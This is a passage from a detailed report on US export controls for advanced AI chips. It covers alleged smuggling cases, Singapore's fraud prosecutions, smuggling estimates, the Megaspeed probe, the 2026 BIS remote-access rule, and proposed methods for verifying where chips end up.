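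According to Fortune (2025), the indictment alleges that Ho, Li and Jing Chen, who was in the US on a student visa, found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another US company. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics business in Alabama, allegedly supplied some of the chips. He did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

Prosecutors describe four exports, two of which law enforcement stopped. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip whose total processing performance, 4,992, is just above the main US threshold. The stopped exports involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. The group did not apply for a licence, and it allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China, wrote fake contracts and lied about where the chips were going.

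The Department of Justice does not explain how investigators found the group. The licensing system was unlikely to detect it, because the first purchase was a domestic sale from Alabama to Florida, like Aum Shinrikyo's chemical purchases in Japan. A licence was required only when the chips left the country, and by then they belonged to people who allegedly meant to ignore the requirement.

### Operation Gatekeeper

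Three weeks later US officials announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Houston. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty in the case on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and the recipients.

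KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. The US attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, described Hao Global as a shell company with almost no assets. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the purchases. A supplier that had asked how such a company could afford its orders would have had good reason to stop selling to it.

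The $160 million includes attempted exports, so the chips that reached China were worth less than that. Ganjei said the authorities had seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and stopped about $100 million more from going overseas.

Prosecutors also charged two other men, who allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. One of them, Fanyue Gong, owned a technology company in New York. The complaint against him alleges that intermediaries bought chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. It also alleges that workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

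Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for the logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly led discussions about a cover story to get it released.

The Justice Department does not say what first led investigators to the network. Investigators arrested Hsu in May 2025, about six months before they arrested Yuan and Gong, and he agreed to cooperate, according to Covering Katy News. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. He faced up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge.

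### The Supermicro servers

By far the largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, which the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Sun was a contractor described in the indictment as a broker and "fixer".

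*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes the indictment in detail, including the alleged route of the servers, which contained H100s, H200s and B200s. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to a Southeast Asian customer, called Company-1 in the indictment, and brokers passed them on to buyers in China.

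The indictment alleges that sales of servers to Company-1 came to $2.5 billion or more from about 2024 onward. Its most specific allegation of diversion is that servers worth more than $510 million went to Company-1 and then to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. News reports often give the $2.5 billion sales figure as the value of the servers the defendants diverted.

As Company-1 bought more, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. The conspirators also allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas so that an auditor would find the expected number of machines.

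They allegedly used the same trick on the US government. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to check on servers that, according to the indictment, were already in China. Sun and another broker had allegedly prepared replicas with labels and serial numbers, and Sun allegedly made false statements to the officer. The Khan network had relied on officials never visiting the end user, but here an official did visit, and the visit alone did not reveal the fraud. The three men were charged three months later, though the summary does not say whether the check helped to expose them.

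Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. Its chief executive later argued that the accused had deceived the company too.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, a date Fortune (2026) confirms. *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the trial was delayed because a grand jury had ordered Supermicro to hand over documents, which Liaw's lawyer said could be material to the defence.

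On 8 October, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His lawyer declined to comment, according to the Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea makes it hard to argue that no diversion took place, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew. Chang was still a fugitive in October.

### Later cases

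A week before Sun's plea, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced three charges against him. He allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers needed no US licence, and then used freight companies to send the servers on to China.

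The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips in one order for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment.

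In another case from March 2026, three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, to be shipped through Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* names them as Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English.

| Case | Alleged value | Alleged route to China | Latest reported stage |
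|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | At least $3.89 million received from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | From US warehouses, with false labels and papers | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan in custody, December 2025 |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1 | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw's trial due March 2027; Chang a fugitive |
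| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars | Thailand | Charged, March 2026 |
| Lui | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested, October 2026 |

Penalties may be lighter than the charges suggest. Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). One case doesn't establish a pattern, but a broker who expects to make millions might risk a sentence that short, as some of Khan's suppliers perhaps did.

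### Fraud charges in Singapore

Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers from Dell and Supermicro. Two were executives of Aperia Cloud Services, a local company that rented out Nvidia computing power. Prosecutors allege that they told a supplier the servers would go only to the authorised end user. The third man faced a separate charge of lying about who would use the equipment. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. He put their value at about US$390 million.

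Singapore charged all three with fraud rather than export offences. Its export control law follows the supplier groups' lists, and its government says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, such as US chip controls. But lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime in Singapore, whether or not the goods are subject to export controls.

Fraud charges can get around the lack of a common list, because almost every country has a law against fraud. But they work only if someone deceived the seller. Raymond allegedly knew that his chips were going to China, and a Singaporean supplier who knew the same would not have been a victim. Prosecutors also need evidence of what the buyer told the seller, and that evidence may be in another country.

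Taiwan has also begun bringing cases. Taiwanese authorities searched the homes of six people in connection with Supermicro servers and later indicted nine more people over the smuggling of Nvidia B300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

### Whom the brokers served

All the American defendants were allegedly brokers or suppliers for customers in China. The public accounts rarely identify those customers. In the Florida case they are unnamed buyers whom the defendants found in China. In Gatekeeper, prosecutors mentioned a Chinese AI company in the charges against Gong and Yuan but did not speculate about whether a foreign government was involved.

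Tom's Hardware reports that the servers in the Supermicro case went to a company in Thailand and then to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware.

The Lui case may be different, because the Los Angeles Times reports that he allegedly sold to the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, an agency report on the same charges, mentions only buyers in China. Whether the government was a buyer matters because US officials justify the controls largely by military risk. Ganjei said that the Gatekeeper chips could help to design weapons and operate drones. The hardware can be used in these ways, but this does not show that any of these buyers wanted it for those purposes.

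None of these cases involves a group that wanted the chips for itself, so they are weak evidence about how an extremist organisation would obtain AI hardware or whether the controls would stop it. Such a group would probably need far fewer chips than a Chinese technology company. One H100 server costs about $280,000 at the price Lui allegedly paid, and buying one inside the United States would not involve the order volumes that worried Supermicro's compliance staff.

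### How many chips have reached China

The Center for a New American Security, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It relied heavily on press reports and other indirect evidence, which it warned was limited. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips through the end of 2025.

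The two ranges cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. But each is very wide, because nobody keeps a record of successful smuggling. Researchers have to work from court cases, traders' claims, and sales to countries that seem to buy more chips than they can use, all of which require guesswork. A reseller may exaggerate his stock, and a Malaysian data centre may have bought its chips legally to rent to Chinese customers. Researchers must also decide how to treat disputed cases such as Megaspeed, which denies diverting chips.

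A single network can also change the total considerably. The Center published its estimate in June 2025, before any of the American cases above became public.

Servers like those in the Lui case usually hold eight chips, so the price in that case works out at about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the $2.5 billion of Supermicro sales would amount to about 71,000 chips, and the Florida, Gatekeeper and Lui cases would add about 14,000. The real total is probably lower, since B200s cost more and the authorities stopped some of the shipments. Even if every allegation is true, by this rough count the prosecutions cover less than a third of Epoch AI's lowest estimate and about a twentieth of its highest. It is unclear from the public evidence whether most smuggling has gone unpunished or the estimates are too high.

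### Few inspectors and a suspended rule

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million to cover every controlled product and every destination. The alleged Supermicro diversions in a few weeks of that spring were worth more than twice that budget. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026.

BIS carries out more than a thousand checks on foreign buyers in a typical year, with about a dozen officers posted abroad. The Center for a New American Security noted in 2025 that only one of them was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. Almost all the routes in the table above run through that region.

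More inspectors would help, but the replica servers suggest they would also need better methods. Anyone with the right stickers can fool an officer who compares serial numbers with a list. Switching on a sample of machines would be a much stronger test, though it takes longer and needs technical skill. The weakness of serial-number checks is one of the main arguments for chips that can report their own location.

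BIS has also tried to make its lists harder to evade. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least half owned by one or more of them. Previously, a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary that it had set up. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, after the United States and China reached a trade truce in which Beijing suspended some of its controls on rare earths. The rule was to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

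Exporters complain that the rule makes them investigate the owners of every customer, including small shareholdings that add up to half. These checks are burdensome, and ownership records in many countries are incomplete. The rule would also have made little difference in the cases above. The alleged owners of Janford Realtor were two individuals, and AI chips for China already needed a licence regardless of who owned the buyer. The rule is more useful against a listed company that openly owns subsidiaries than against a broker who creates a front.

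### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He added that the company's newest systems weigh almost two tonnes, so nobody could slip one into a bag. After the Florida arrests, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that data centres are large and complex, and that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.

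Huang's claim is no longer tenable. Hsu and Sun have pleaded guilty, and the indictments describe complete servers shipped by ordinary freight, the normal way to move two-tonne machines. Nvidia has also shifted its position. After Lui's arrest in October 2026, it called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said that its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to NDTV Profit. Rizzo's point about repairs is better. A Chinese buyer of smuggled servers pays extra and has no warranty, so evading the controls is costly even when they fail to stop a sale.

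Huang also argues that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips have to buy domestic ones, and the revenue pays for better designs. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, has gained customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia.

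Lifting the export controls might not win back the Chinese market. China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some chips that Nvidia could still legally sell them. Chinese developers have also complained about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The scale of the alleged smuggling also suggests that domestic chips are worse or harder to get, since few companies would otherwise pay brokers and risk losing their shipments.

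US policy as a whole has become harder to defend. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that officials announced Operation Gatekeeper on the same day that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Under the licensing policy that followed, an approved exporter can sell the same models that Hsu smuggled. The government can answer that licensed sales come with a volume cap and independent testing, both of which smugglers avoid. This distinction is legally reasonable, but prosecutors will find it harder to tell a jury that the chips themselves are too dangerous for China to have.

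The evidence suggests that the controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China and have forced some buyers to depend on brokers who can be caught. They have not stopped a determined customer with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. Nobody can say how much computing power the controls have kept from China until the number of smuggled chips is better known.

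## Megaspeed and the 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting servers in another country, sending its data and programs there over the internet, and getting back a trained model. US export controls generally allowed this remote access until November 2026. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of advanced US chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres serving Chinese customers, and probably also to chips that went on to China. US authorities are investigating whether the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed took part in sending chips on to China.

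### Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented capacity to Chinese firms. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* describes the company as Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia and cites a New York Times report that it bought nearly $2 billion of chips through its Malaysian subsidiary. At $35,000 a chip, roughly the price in the Lui case, $2 billion would buy about 57,000 chips, so the two figures probably cover different purchases.

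Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports from Megaspeed's business filings that the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Megaspeed spent only $844,555 in cash on investing activities in 2024, so cash purchases can't explain most of the increase in assets. It may have bought the hardware on credit or with customers' money, which would be legal, but a supplier would have had good reason to ask who was paying.

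According to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS officers and Singapore police made an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which both departments confirmed on 16 November 2026. They have not announced any charges.

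Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is lawful, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him.

Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips and later said it had found substantially all of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, but has not disclosed how many chips it owns or what BIS examined during its inspections.

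Nvidia's statement is evidence against a very large diversion, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Even 1% of 136,000 chips would be 1,360, worth about $48 million at the price above. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in finding the chips where they were supposed to be, and replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case could mislead an auditor.

### Shipping, renting and ownership

Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that hardware related to Megaspeed had left his country, although the trade ministry was still examining the matter.

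Renting the chips to Chinese companies was generally lawful. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that the Export Administration Regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence. But in May 2025, according to the National Law Review, BIS announced that exporters might need a licence if they knew, or had reason to know, that the chips would be used to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and certain other countries.

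Ownership is a separate problem because the 2023 controls also cover purchases abroad by companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026 because its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had confused companies.

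Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023, a name also used by a gaming company in Shenzhen. US senator Tom Cotton describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned company, but its filings list a Singapore company, Swiftdata, as its only owner. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, its purchases could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. No authority has publicly established this.

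### The new control on data centres

On 19 November 2026 BIS brought into force an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". An interim final rule is binding at once, while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes their role as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

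The announcement refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". Recent US government texts use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", and the new term does not imply a machine smarter than people. The rule did not change the technical definitions of the controlled chips, so an H100 counts as an SI chip.

The central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. It is an end-use control, and it requires a licence when all of these conditions apply:

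1. Someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory is exempt.
2. That person has "knowledge" that the item is going to a data centre in any foreign country. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.
3. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5.

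Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips in a group. National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

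Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a Beijing company, 300 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company and 5,000 to a Norwegian bank. On WilmerHale's reading, BIS adds up all the restricted companies' access, which here means the first two customers' but not the bank's. Those two rent 800 chips between them, or about 12.7 million TPP, so a supplier that knows this needs a licence to send the data centre more chips. If the Singapore subsidiary rented 50 fewer chips, the total would fall to about 11.9 million, and section 744.24 would no longer apply.

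The threshold is low for the industry. Reaching it would take 95 servers with eight H100s each, which would cost about $27 million at the price in the Lui case. Megaspeed's reported 136,000 chips would be about 180 times the limit even if all were H100s, though only those available to restricted customers would count. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer obtain 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s have a combined rated power of about half a megawatt.

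TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips the customers can use at once, not on how long they can use them. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year can do about 45 times as much computing as one that rents 800 for a week, but only the second is over the limit. A limit on chip-hours would be a better measure of the computing available for training a model. But it would require continuous metering, and a supplier could not apply it when deciding whether to make a sale.

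### Linked sites and exempt uses

BIS counts "linked data centers" together toward the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings. Data centers are linked if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", whether the connection is physical or digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

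A Chinese company might instead rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. If the sites were not linked, each would stay below the threshold, and the providers might not know about one another. Training one large model across five clusters would be harder than training it on one, but the company could easily run five smaller projects.

The rule also exempts access used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS and the software does not generate new content. This spares online shops and social media companies from a licence requirement that has little to do with military risk. But an H100 that ranks videos can also train a language model, so the operator has to trust its customer or monitor the work.

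### When chips already in place change use

Traditional end-use controls apply when goods move to a new country or owner. BIS now also treats a change in what a foreign data centre does with its chips as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack. If the Norwegian data centre bought its chips for local banks and later rented 800 of them to Chinese companies, its operator would need authorisation.

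WilmerHale points out that this applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that US-owned data centres are not exempt. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers that do not need a licence for the original sale must warn recipients that they will need one if they later cross the threshold.

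Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to keep doing so. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to grant the licence.

WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition from which these licences would exempt the operator, or specifically define "significant" for this duty, though BIS apparently means the same 12 million TPP. BIS can certainly refuse future shipments to a data centre that ignores the deadline, but it is less clear that it could punish the operator for continuing to serve existing customers.

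The rule could affect projects still under construction. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* cites a New York Times report that A201, a data centre in Malaysia, is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, mainly to provide computing power to a Chinese technology company. That much hardware would almost certainly exceed the rule's threshold.

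### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier normally investigates the buyer. Under the new rule it must also obtain information about the checks the foreign data centre makes on its own customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

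Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, because of the words "to or for", a licence may also be necessary when a customer with no Chinese owner rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies such a company with models. The data centre therefore also needs to know something about its customers' customers, which will be difficult for the Malaysian operators that promise confidentiality or only rent out space and power.

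BIS had already imposed a similar duty in China itself. Its January 2026 policy on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese recipient to screen its customers and prevent prohibited parties from gaining remote access.

Megaspeed shows how little a company registry may reveal. A check that stopped at its immediate owner would find Swiftdata, a Singapore company with two Singaporean officers. The press reported that Alice Huang's term as managing director ended in November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Whatever the explanation, a supplier that relied on the list of registered officers could have missed the person running the company. The requirement to ask about control as well as ownership is therefore sensible, though control is much harder to prove.

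These checks work best when a customer tells the truth or refuses to answer, but a broker will probably lie. He can set up a company in Singapore, name a local director and present a contract with an invented client. The presumption of knowledge applies when information is missing, so a supplier that receives complete and convincing false documents may have no reason to stop the sale.

Renting does give investigators an advantage, because a cloud customer must keep paying and logging in, whereas a smuggler needs to deceive the seller only until the chips have left. The provider can see where the payments come from and cut off access if the customer's story stops being credible. This helps only if the provider is honest, because a provider that is itself the broker has a reason to change the records.

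### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. The requirement applies to any quantity and any use. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

This makes the route Lui allegedly used much harder. A supplier would now normally have to apply to BIS before shipping servers to a customer in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS will decide each application individually. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement.

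Singapore will be a test of these criteria, because it refuses to enforce US chip controls but is expanding its Aperia fraud case. Prosecutors have brought 41 charges against an executive of two companies that bought 917 servers from an Aperia company. They allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were connected to crime. The case now involves five people and six companies, Tom's Hardware reports.

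The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents, including the parties and their parents, the final destination, any additional end users, and the model, TPP and quantity of the chips. The exemption lets large US cloud companies keep building in the region without waiting for a licence each time.

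It could also attract brokers. Janford Realtor was a US company, and a similar front could set up a Malaysian subsidiary that appeared to qualify for the exemption. Officials would receive a report only after the shipment, and by then the chips might be in China. A broker could also move to a sixth country. BIS can add countries to the list, but it would first have to notice the new route.

### Customers based elsewhere

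Whether Section 744.24 applies depends on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters. BIS defends the rule partly on the grounds that advanced computing could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction or support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Terrorists and criminals could also use advanced computing for these purposes, but the rule does not apply to them unless they belong to or work for a company that is headquartered, or has a parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country.

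If a group like Aum Shinrikyo existed in Japan today, it could rent 10,000 H100s from a Japanese data centre without triggering the new section. Aum already owned companies that could have signed the contract. The rule lets BIS tell an individual supplier that it needs a licence, but under section 744.24 this power applies to the same restricted kind of data centre use. The May 2025 policy on training models for weapons is also tied to China and certain other countries. Laws against material support for terrorism could cover the rental if the provider knew who its customer was.

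An extremist group in Iran or China would meet the geographical part of the test if officials regarded it as a company. But it would be unlikely to rent 758 H100s, the threshold that separates large commercial projects from small ones. A group that wanted to adapt an existing model could probably do so with far fewer chips. BIS designed the rule mainly to deal with Chinese companies, so this gap doesn't mean the rule has failed.

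A Chinese cloud business could also try to hide its headquarters by moving its registered office to Singapore and selling its shares to a trusted partner, while still taking instructions from Beijing. The rule's preamble cites "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" as a reason to look at control as well as ownership. But law firms already give different accounts of whom the rule covers. Jones Day includes customers located in the restricted countries or owned or controlled by people there, while most of the other firms define the covered companies by their headquarters and ultimate parent.

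The rule also leaves a gap for data centres inside the United States. As written, it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, because those chips have not left the country. US officials can question an American provider and demand its records far more easily than they can with one in Malaysia. Even so, it is odd that a Chinese company needs a licence to use 800 chips in Norway but not to use 8,000 in Texas.

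### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS had earlier advised that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not send the user any of these. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to regulate that service and doubts whether the Act authorizes all of the rule.

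BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act weakens its legal case for the rule. The bill, which has some bipartisan support but has not become law, would give BIS explicit power to restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud computing. A company challenging the rule could argue that BIS would not have needed new legislation if it already had the authority. BIS could reply that agencies often ask Congress to settle a doubtful point without conceding it.

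The legal argument for the rule is good for new chip sales, because serving Chinese companies is an end use, just as running a supercomputer in China was under the 2022 controls. The argument is weaker for chips already abroad, because calling a new rental contract a "transfer" stretches the ordinary meaning of the word when the machine has not moved or changed hands.

The dispute over past exports may matter even more to Megaspeed. BIS now argues that the 2023 licence requirement for chips exported "for an entity" based in China always covered exports to some data centres outside China. Under this interpretation, an exporter needed a licence if the Chinese company bought the chips directly or indirectly, or used more than half of the data centre's total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

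Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had always existed unnoticed. The published record makes their criticism persuasive. Besides the advice of 2009 and 2014, BIS (2026) wrote in its May guidance that bona fide data centre operators could keep using their chips "until further notice". The assurance covered only operators otherwise complying with the rules, so it was not a promise that every rental was legal. But it would be hard to persuade a court that an operator should have known in 2024 what BIS first explained clearly in 2026.

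Prosecutors could avoid this dispute in the Megaspeed case if they proved that chips physically went to China. If the evidence showed only rentals, they would probably have to defend BIS's new interpretation of the 2023 rule.

### The burden on companies and the reasons for the rule

Law firms have published most of the objections to the rule. Their practical complaints are reasonable, though the firms earn fees from explaining complicated rules and their clients will have to comply with this one. A server manufacturer has to collect private information about companies it has no contract with. A data centre has to trace who owns its customers and decide what "control" means. Both have to monitor use after delivery, and an operator with several sites needs to know whether BIS will treat them as one. Companies can ask for changes during the comment period, but they have to follow the rule while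 they wait.

Another objection is that Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad depend on suppliers the United States can influence, and ending that access could push them towards Chinese chips. Huang gave a similar warning about the controls on sales. A provider can immediately cut off a Chinese customer's access to rented chips by ending the contract, which isn't possible with smuggled chips. Washington could have allowed rentals under supervision and kept the option of ending them.

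The case for the rule starts from the purpose of the chip controls, which is to limit the computing power available to certain companies. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is just as useful as one trained on the same chips in Shanghai, and its developer can download the finished weights. If renting remains legal at any scale, the controls mainly add a cloud provider's profit margin to the cost of training. Cutting off access later may not help, because a Chinese company can have its finished model long before anyone decides to end the contract.

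This reply is convincing for large training projects, where the controls would otherwise have little purpose. It is less convincing for a threshold of 758 H100s, which is small compared with Megaspeed's reported imports. A higher threshold would have let BIS concentrate its few inspectors on the few operators with tens of thousands of chips. Licensing could partly compensate, since BIS will review each application individually and could approve small commercial projects. But the same limited staff must review these applications, and the first deadline for existing data centres is in February 2027.

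## Tracking where chips are after sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies mainly on documents and occasional visits to learn where exported chips are. Brokers have allegedly found ways to fake both. Researchers, lawmakers and Nvidia have since proposed better ways to check where a chip is, who is using it and for what after it leaves the United States.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ten methods that could be working within about a year.

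| Method | What it checks | Who would run it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low |
| On-site inspection | Location | BIS or auditor | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Location | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Random requests to send in a chip | Location | BIS or auditor | High |
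| Signal delay | Location | Chip maker, with exporters or users | High |
| Deeper customer checks | User | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| Audits of those customer checks | User | Auditor, with BIS review | Medium |
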